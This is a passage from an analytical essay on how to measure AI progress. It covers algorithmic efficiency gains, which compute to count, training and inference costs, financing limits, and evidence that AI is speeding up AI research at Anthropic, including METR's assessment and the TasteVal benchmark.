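| Ho and colleagues, direct method | Models matched by capability | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, overall view | Catch-up, recent and next year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess was about 10-fold a year for all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, provided one takes the interval seriously. A training run that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 10^25 in a little over three years at 2-fold a year, or in about seven months at 50-fold.

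More data of the same kind may not narrow this range much, because outsiders have to estimate the compute behind most closed models. Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations suggests that those estimates can be wrong in a consistent direction. If outsiders overestimate the compute of recent models, they underestimate how efficient the methods have become.

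### Gains that depend on scale

A rate of 10-fold a year is hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. Ho points out that it implies a roughly million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and whose algorithms look fairly similar.

Better data explain part of the gap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined seven public training recipes with seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. At 10^19 operations, the newest dataset reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold reduction that multiplying the separate gains would give.

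This is much slower than even the old 3-fold estimate. Patel and Han used only public methods and fairly easy tests, so they were bound to miss some of the progress at leading companies. They also think many improvements help only in larger models, which Gundlach and colleagues set out to test.

Gundlach and colleagues removed recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most saved less than half the compute. Even after adding estimates from other studies for improvements they couldn't test, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, whereas the 2024 paper had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

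They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, over a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The two scaling laws had different exponents, so the gap widened as compute grew, and no single value of f could describe it.

Extended to the training budgets of 2023, the curves give the following gains:

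- The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 352-fold.
- A better balance between model size and training data, which Hoffmann's scaling laws introduced, accounts for 3.7-fold.
- All the other innovations in the reconstruction account for 2.6-fold.

Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two that depend on scale account for 88% of the logarithm of that total. With only 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as small as 20-fold. A company with large data centers has therefore seen far faster algorithmic progress than a university laboratory with access to the same papers.

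The measured rate of progress also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. These models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. The example includes no new inventions after the first year, so the 63% comes entirely from using an old invention in larger training runs.

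The weakest part of the argument is the extrapolation from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI notes that applying the results to frontier budgets means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The 2024 paper had looked for changing exponents in historical data and found almost none, but that was a weak test. Large budgets and better methods arrived together, which makes it hard to tell whether the curve became steeper or moved sideways. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports the general pattern. It puts the transformer's advantage at 10-fold to 50-fold at large scale and notes that some innovations do little for small models or even hurt their performance.

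But scale dependence can't be the whole explanation. Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence.

It also matters why so many gains depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues contrast two simple models, with A for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute:

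capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms always help in the first model, but in the second they stop helping once A exceeds T, and capability stays at T² until compute grows. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less restrictive explanation. Researchers expected training runs to keep growing, so they looked for methods suited to large runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different methods and find them. We can't test this with past data, because compute grew throughout the period.

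All this makes effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a single efficiency factor, a less reliable measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies 4.5-fold growth in training compute by a 3-fold gain from better algorithms to get more than 10-fold growth a year. It then multiplies by another 3 for improvements after pretraining, which gives more than 30-fold. The last factor is an informal estimate from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

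The product can roughly summarize years in which compute and methods improved together. It is much less reliable for predicting what happens if one of them stops improving. Under the simple formula, freezing training compute removes the factor of 4.5 and leaves the factor of 3. But if part of the 3 came from using old methods at larger scale, that part would disappear too. A figure for effective compute therefore needs a stated reference method and scale, as well as a measure of capability.

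### Which compute to count

So far the denominator has mostly been the compute for one training run, and usually only for pretraining. That was a reasonable simplification when pretraining used nearly all the compute behind a model's abilities, but Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques developers apply after pretraining.

OpenAI provides the clearest example of capability improving without more pretraining compute. SemiAnalysis's *RL environments and RL for science* reports that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Dividing those gains by the growth in pretraining compute would mean dividing by zero. Including the compute used for reinforcement learning gives a finite rate, but outsiders rarely know how much a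 company used.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, hides compute in the stronger model's training. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, using 3% of the training compute. Counted alone, the student looks more than 30 times as efficient. Including the teacher's training brings the total to 103% of the original compute, so the first student saves nothing. If ten students share one teacher, each accounts for 13%, including its share of the teacher's training, and the saving is about 8-fold.

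Either way of counting can be valid, depending on the question. Someone who already has access to the teacher only has to train the student, so the 3% figure is the relevant one for estimating how quickly a capability can spread. But distillation doesn't show that anyone could have reached the original capability with 3% of the compute, so the figure is a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

The largest omission from a calculation that counts only the final training run is the compute used in the experiments that found its methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and similar estimates for Chinese companies. The other 90% went to runs that did not directly produce a released model.

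Inference compute should be counted separately from training compute. Users add to it every time they run the model, so a combined total would depend on how popular the model is. It is better to compare models that use the same amount of inference compute per task, or to publish each model's score at several levels of inference compute. Scher instead used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting. The small Qwen3 model in Scher's check used so many more tokens in its answers that it cost more to run than the larger model it beat.

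An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a developer's new model scores 12 ECI points higher than its old one, with a pretraining run of the same size. The developer also used a lot of reinforcement learning for the first time, generated training data with other models, and ran many more experiments. Each row below adds another kind of compute to the total, in arbitrary units.

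| Compute counted | Old model | New model | Growth | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10 | 10 | none | undefined |
| + reinforcement learning | 10 | 20 | 2-fold | 12 points |
| + data from other models | 10 | 40 | 4-fold | 6 points |
| + experiments | 40 | 320 | 8-fold | 4 points |

If the new model scored only 6 points higher when both models used the same inference compute, every figure in the last column would halve. The gain from doubling compute could then be anywhere from 2 to 12 points for the same pair of models.

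Counting experiments lowers the return in this example only because their share of total compute rises from 75% to about 88%. If their share had stayed at 75%, the total would have grown 4-fold and the return would have remained at 6 points per doubling. Leaving out a category of compute therefore distorts a trend very little as long as that category grows at the same rate as the rest.

Companies are changing how they use compute too fast for that assumption to hold. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A measure based on final training runs would miss that change, even though the coding models help produce the next generation of methods.

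## What does progress per dollar show?

Money puts very different inputs on one scale. Chips, electricity, failed experiments and researchers' salaries all have a price, whereas a FLOP count covers only the computation. Companies and investors also make their plans in dollars. The three ratios that people call "progress per dollar" each answer a different question:

- Capability per dollar of training: how much does it cost to produce a model this good, for a developer that already knows how?
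- Capability per dollar of research spending, including experiments and staff: how much does it cost a company to advance the frontier?
- The price of running a model at a fixed capability: how much does a user pay for work of a given quality?

Leading companies' training and research bills have risen steeply, while the price of any particular level of capability has dropped.

### Training and research costs

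*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates costs for 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). At that rate, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, compared with $40 million for GPT-4's run.

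It is unclear whether costs stayed on that path. Epoch AI currently estimates faster growth, at 3.5-fold a year. But Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's database and finds that the record cost rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. Poleg's series rises only when a model with a public cost estimate sets a record, so it can miss expensive runs whose developers keep their compute secret.

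Training cost grows 3.5-fold a year and the ECI record rises 14 points a year, so each doubling of cost goes with a gain of nearly 8 points. Each new point costs 3.5 times as much as a point did the year before. But the cost of matching a given model falls about 9-fold a year if the compute needed falls 6-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year.

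Research spending is much larger than spending on final training runs, which took only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. They took the companies' research spending from stock-market filings and converted the FLOP behind each released model into dollars, using assumed chip prices and utilization. About 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, so the difference between the two companies may not be meaningful.

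These shares explain why an imitator can spend so much less than a pioneer. A competitor that knew which of OpenAI's experiments had worked could skip most of the other 90%. In theory, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs, but three companies are too few to test this.

The sums have grown greatly since 2024. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026). About $19 billion of the spending went to research and development, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (*上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*, 2026). For 2026, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute alone (Epoch AI, 2026).

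Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual growth in compute spending at 4-fold for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI.

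Those totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate research spending. Epoch AI's rougher breakdown, based on press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, made up of $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for inference, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

### The price of running a model

Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied widely by task. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) cite Epoch AI's range as 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. They estimate 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

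Much of the gap comes from the unit. A reasoning model can charge less per token and still cost more per answer, because it writes so many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on the market. They then fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is the date, and the logit function stretches scores near 0% and 100%. β₂ measures how fast the price changes at a given score. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5. It fell 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, had only 13 data points, and its interval was wide enough to include no fall. The data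 begin in April 2024, so they miss the price cuts of the first year after GPT-4.

Prices can fall because competition reduces sellers' margins as well as because technology improves. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with open weights, which any company can host, leaving little room for a markup. On mathematics, the price of those models fell only 4.7-fold a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attribute the remaining decline of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms.

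The cost of running the record-setting model on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even as prices fall. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the cost of record performance rises tenfold. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore came from spending more per question. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, the yearly improvement on GPQA-Diamond fell by about half, from 1.30 to 0.68 logits. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and software, where the frontier improved only 12 to 14% faster than the cost-adjusted scores. Even the GPQA-Diamond result depends on which models are included. Controlling for cost made no difference among the seven models that set records, but seven models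 are too few to separate the effect of rising costs from that of time.

### Do longer time horizons come from higher running costs?

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the same concern about METR's time horizons. If a one-minute task costs $1, a two-minute task $2 and so on, models might eventually manage month-long tasks that a person could do for less. Rein replied that METR limited its agents to about 8 million tokens, and that even the longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as hiring an expert. But Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive. Rein said this in September 2025, when the best models had horizons of about two hours.

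If the AI's cost grows in proportion to task length, its cost advantage over a human expert stays the same, because the expert's cost grows in proportion too. The advantage shrinks only if the AI's cost grows faster than task length. METR's horizon is growing about 7-fold a year. If the cost of a task at the horizon grew 18-fold a year, the top of Gundlach and colleagues' range, the AI would become about 2.5 times more expensive relative to a person each year, and a tenfold advantage would disappear in about two and a half years. If the cost grew 3-fold a year, the advantage would widen. The range comes from other benchmarks, so these calculations only illustrate how much the advantage depends on the growth rate of the AI's cost.

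Rein's comparison also doesn't rule out that newer models have longer horizons because they use more tokens. A model could use ten times as many tokens as its predecessor and still be far cheaper than a person. Gundlach and colleagues compared old and new models on the same budget and found similar progress on SWE-bench Verified at every budget. In mathematics, a model costing $0.10 to run through the test could match what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier. This suggests that higher running costs explain little of the progress in software and mathematics up to November 2025. The evidence is weaker for METR's longest tasks, which take people many times longer than a typical software fix.

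### One training run, two prices

GPT-4's training run cost $40 million or $800 million, depending on the accounting. The higher figure is what Cottier and colleagues estimate it cost to buy the hardware. The chips were still useful afterwards, so the lower figure includes only the value they lost during the run, plus electricity.

The calculation assumes that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear. Suppose the chips had been on the market for two years when training began, and the run took three months. The hardware's value would have dropped from $800 million to about $420 million by then. During the run it would lose about 8% of that, or $34 million, and electricity would bring the run's total cost close to $40 million.

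A newcomer would need the $800 million up front, while a company that already owned the chips could do another run for $40 million. Renting falls in between, since estimates based on cloud prices are on average about twice as high as those for owned hardware. GPT-4's capability per dollar is therefore 20 times as high using the $40 million figure as using the $800 million one. Estimated cost growth depends much less on the method, at 2.4-fold a year for owned hardware and 2.5-fold for both renting and buying. Any comparison between companies, or any law that sets duties by spending, needs to specify which method it uses.

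Even with one method, the same computation can cost two companies different amounts. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that one TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to manufacture, while a comparable graphics chip would have sold for about $12,100. The $2,200 excludes Google's design costs, but much of the gap is the margin other companies pay a chipmaker such as Nvidia.

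Progress per dollar also depends on when and how compute is bought. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, chip performance per dollar is nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubles as buyers move to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Compute also costs more at short notice. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because of compute on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Progress per dollar can fall in such a quarter even if every operation is as productive as before. Cloud credits cause the opposite problem, because a company can use a lot of compute while paying little cash. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 include such credits from Microsoft.

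Outsiders can't tell how much compute Google and Meta use for frontier research, because the same data centers serve cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents (an H100 is a common Nvidia chip) at the end of 2025. That range alone makes any figure for its spending uncertain by a factor of 2.5.

Staff pay adds a further distortion. It made up 29 to 49% of development costs for the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, but at most a third excluding shares in the company. When a company's valuation rises, the shares it grants may be worth more, so the same work by the same researchers looks more expensive. Headline losses are an even worse guide to research spending. OpenAI's net loss of about $39 billion in 2025 included roughly $30 billion from revaluing its investors' stakes.

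### How long spending can keep growing

Despite these problems, spending data can show when growth will become unaffordable, which dates and FLOP counts can't. Anthropic's compute spending is close to $40 billion a year. If it grew 4-fold annually, it would reach $160 billion in late 2027, $640 billion in 2028 and more than $2.5 trillion in 2029. According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI by all companies is approaching $1 trillion a year. Growth at this rate probably can't last much longer than two more years.

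OpenAI already expects its spending growth to slow. It plans to spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028, according to OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s Finances Ahead of Their IPOs*. Compared with the $19 billion it spent on research and development in 2025, that is roughly a doubling each year.

In the short run, companies can borrow to pay for compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for data centers and chips that Anthropic will use, under a plan it announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for the chips. Broadcom, which profits from the deal as a supplier, guaranteed $30 billion of that, and most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion had no guarantee and paid 8.5%, so some lenders were willing to rely on Anthropic itself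 for a higher rate. Google gave similar support to the data centers. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

That conclusion seems right for projects already under way, but it is less convincing for the next tenfold increase, which depends on revenue continuing to grow. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's quarterly growth then slowed from 144% to 47%, Nolan reports, while its spending commitments reached $895.4 billion, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The guarantors' resources are also limited. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five large technology companies, including Google's parent, would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

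Even with unlimited money, bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimates the following lead times:

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
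| About $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. The delays accumulate because investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next. Epoch AI calculates that a company whose compute grew 2.2-fold a year would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 without the delays and around 2035 with them.

The calculation is somewhat dated, since OpenAI's compute spending now grows 3-fold a year. Lead times can also shrink, as when xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be smaller than it estimates, but still expects a slowdown. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build, so much of the compute available in 2028 depends on what companies order in 2026.

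Training runs could keep growing for a while after growth in total compute slows. Final runs take only a small share of research compute, so a company could give them more. Epoch AI thinks this could sustain 5-fold annual growth in training compute for another year or two. The company would then run fewer experiments, which would give its researchers fewer chances to find better methods.

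## What does progress per researcher-hour show when AI does part of the research?

When people did nearly all AI research, dividing progress by the number of researchers gave an estimate of research productivity. Economists have long done this for other industries, and they usually find that research productivity falls over time.

### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an equation called the idea production function:

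dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, which for AI could be algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ describes how the rate of discovery changes when more people work at the same time. Doubling the staff doubles the rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because people duplicate each other's work.

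The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, technology can keep growing at the same percentage rate forever if β is zero, but its growth rate keeps falling if β is positive.

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* using Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping the law going took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. That increase came over some 21 doublings, so each doubling required about 14% more research effort than the one before, which makes β about 0.2 times λ.

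Their result depends on counting progress in percentages, because the number of transistors each researcher added to a chip rose enormously over the same period. Their count of researchers is also partly a measure of spending, because they calculated it by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

The exponents matter even more once AI supplies the research input. Suppose AI does all the research, and better algorithms make it proportionally more productive. Then I is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up on its own if λ is larger than β, but slows if λ is smaller, unless the company adds something else.

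If AI labor counts as research input, input could grow much faster than it ever has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth in global research effort below 5% a year, and estimates that AI's total cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. But adding AI labor to human labor assumes that AI can do any part of the work.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, research consists of many complementary tasks, and only people can do some of them. Better technology gets more AI research out of each unit of compute and also shrinks the human-only share of tasks. In the strictest case, where research needs every task in a fixed proportion, a human-only share of 10% limits the speedup to tenfold, no matter how much AI labor the company has. Cutting that share to 5% raises the limit to twentyfold,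 but getting more AI research out of each unit of compute doesn't raise it.

### Can labor replace compute?

That model leaves out the compute for experiments, which could be a bottleneck of its own. A more general formula for research input combines labor (L) and research compute (K):

I = [s × L^ρ + (1−s) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here s is the weight on labor, and ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Labor and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back research. When σ equals 1, the formula reduces to fixed exponents, as in Greenblatt's labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

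The table shows how much research input grows if labor increases while research compute stays the same, with equal weights on both.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | no limit |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3-fold | no limit |

People who expect compute to limit AI research think σ is well below 1, so they expect a company with millions of AI researchers to mostly accumulate untested ideas. Others think researchers with little compute can design smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and catch mistakes before running them.

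Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether compute and labor are substitutes or complements. They estimated that the two are substitutes in their baseline model but complements in their "frontier experiments" model, which accounts for the size of the leading AI models.

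The same data can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Economists often infer σ from how companies change their mix of inputs when prices change. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to salaries, and companies respond by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. This strong shift toward the cheaper input implies a σ of 2. Now suppose that frontier models also grew 100-fold, and that a useful experiment has to grow with them. Each researcher then runs the same number of experiments as before, and each experiment costs 10 times as much relative to a salary. Companies did not cut back on experiments per researcher when the relative price rose tenfold, which implies a σ of zero.

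So the disagreement is largely about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the biggest algorithmic gains grow with scale favors the frontier version. But developers routinely fit scaling laws to small models and extrapolate, so experiments probably don't have to grow as fast as frontier models do. The data are too limited to show much more. Anthropic dates from 2021 and DeepSeek from 2023, so the four companies provide fewer than 30 company-years, nearly all from before AI did much research.

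AI labor also makes labor and compute harder to separate as inputs, because it runs on compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat experimental compute and inference compute as separate inputs to better algorithms. A company with a fixed number of chips can run more AI researchers only by running fewer experiments. If it adds AI researchers much faster than human ones, each additional AI researcher contributes less, because people still have to do the parts that AI can't.

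### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models, but that METR had restricted access to those models and to internal systems.

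METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but Bot Mutiny reports that it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. A twofold speedup is close to a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers plausibly crossed by July.

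Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in pace. Adding newer, unreleased internal models makes that explanation harder to defend and raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay's fit suggests both a jump and a faster pace afterwards.

The acceleration is weaker in data from the whole industry. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. IFP, a think tank, notes that Epoch AI's independent data showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Anthropic could still have accelerated, because a company that starts behind can improve quickly for some time before its models surpass the industry's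 best.

METR guessed that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. AI's share of Anthropic's total progress is smaller. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, or a little under 40% of all current progress. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be advancing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Tadepalli argues that research compute could still explain much of the speedup. Outsiders can't judge between these explanations because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

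Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have ended the argument.

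Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. Bot Mutiny describes several disclosures that help them decide how much to trust it. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

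METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". So the speedup seems to come mainly from AI helping people do research. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but METR's analysis of bottlenecks is not public.

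### TasteVal

A company-wide estimate combines many kinds of help. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures one of them, experimental taste, which is the ability to design experiments and learn from the results.

The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks modeled on frontier AI research. The model being tested proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Every model uses the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. A run ends after 40 hours of computation on an H100 chip or 120 hours of clock time. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the human baseline.

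The result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 chip-hours to reach a given score and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the 20 models tested, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did.

Good taste matters to the dispute over bottlenecks because it makes scarce compute more productive. AI could therefore ease a compute shortage as well as be slowed by one. Under Greenblatt's formula, making all of a company's experimental compute 2.3 times as productive would speed up research by about 45% (2.3^0.45 ≈ 1.45), even with no additional labor.

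The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be correct if scores level off as a run continues. Suppose an expert scores 60 after 10 chip-hours, 62 after 20 and 64 after 40. A model that scores 64 after 10 chip-hours is only four points ahead of the expert's score at that point, but it is four times as efficient. The multiplier is the better measure of how much compute AI can save, while final scores are more useful for judging whether it finds better solutions.

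TasteVal gives the model a problem to work on, but much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding which problems are worth the effort. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing that skill by asking models to judge 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. Agreement is an imperfect standard, since a model that disagrees with the researchers may be right. Still, the result suggests that a model can be good at running a research project but less good at choosing one.

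### Human hours and effective hours

Suppose 100 researchers with AI help make twice as much progress as they used to, and the AI does work that would otherwise have taken 300 more researchers.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 100 | 100 |
| AI labor, in researcher equivalents | 0 | 300 |
| Progress per year | 1 | 2 |
| Progress per human hour, relative to before | 1 | 2 |
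| Progress per effective hour, relative to before | 1 | 0.5 |

When AI does part of the research, measured productivity can double or halve depending on whether the AI's work counts as labor. Suppose AI quadruples effective labor while human hours and compute stay the same. If labor and compute both have an exponent of 0.5, the research produces 4^0.5, or two, times as much progress. Progress per human hour doubles, but progress per effective hour, which includes the AI's work, halves. Both figures are valid. Progress per effective hour falls because each hour of labor has less compute for experiments, even if nobody has become worse at research.

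Headcount is easy to obtain, but the figure of 300 is hard to obtain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines AI as providing a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if a company would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance and instead have its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, without getting tired. This acceleration is more useful than having four times as many employees, because a larger staff duplicates work. If λ is 0.5, matching it would take 16 times the staff.

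The simplest way to estimate the acceleration is to ask employees. In March 2026, the median respondent to Anthropic's survey of its staff estimated that AI had raised output fourfold. But METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR has since been unable to run such a trial because developers no longer want to work without AI.

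Code is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculated that the eightfold increase would raise research output per person by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else.

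This estimate hardly depends on whether code can substitute for other research work. If it can't, researchers would spend less time coding and much more on everything else, so AI would have to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for them to write eight times as much code. If code is a close substitute, they would code nearly all day, and making each hour 4.2 times as productive would be enough. Across that range, Kwa gets a total gain between 2.75 and 3.07.

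The quality of the code matters more. AI may write more lines to do the same job, and it also writes code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Suppose it builds a dashboard that would have taken a person 40 hours but is only 5 to 20% as valuable as normal work. That dashboard should count as 2 to 8 hours of labor, not 40. After adjusting for wordier code and for smaller gains on high-stakes code, Kwa gets 1.84 to 2.08, though Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

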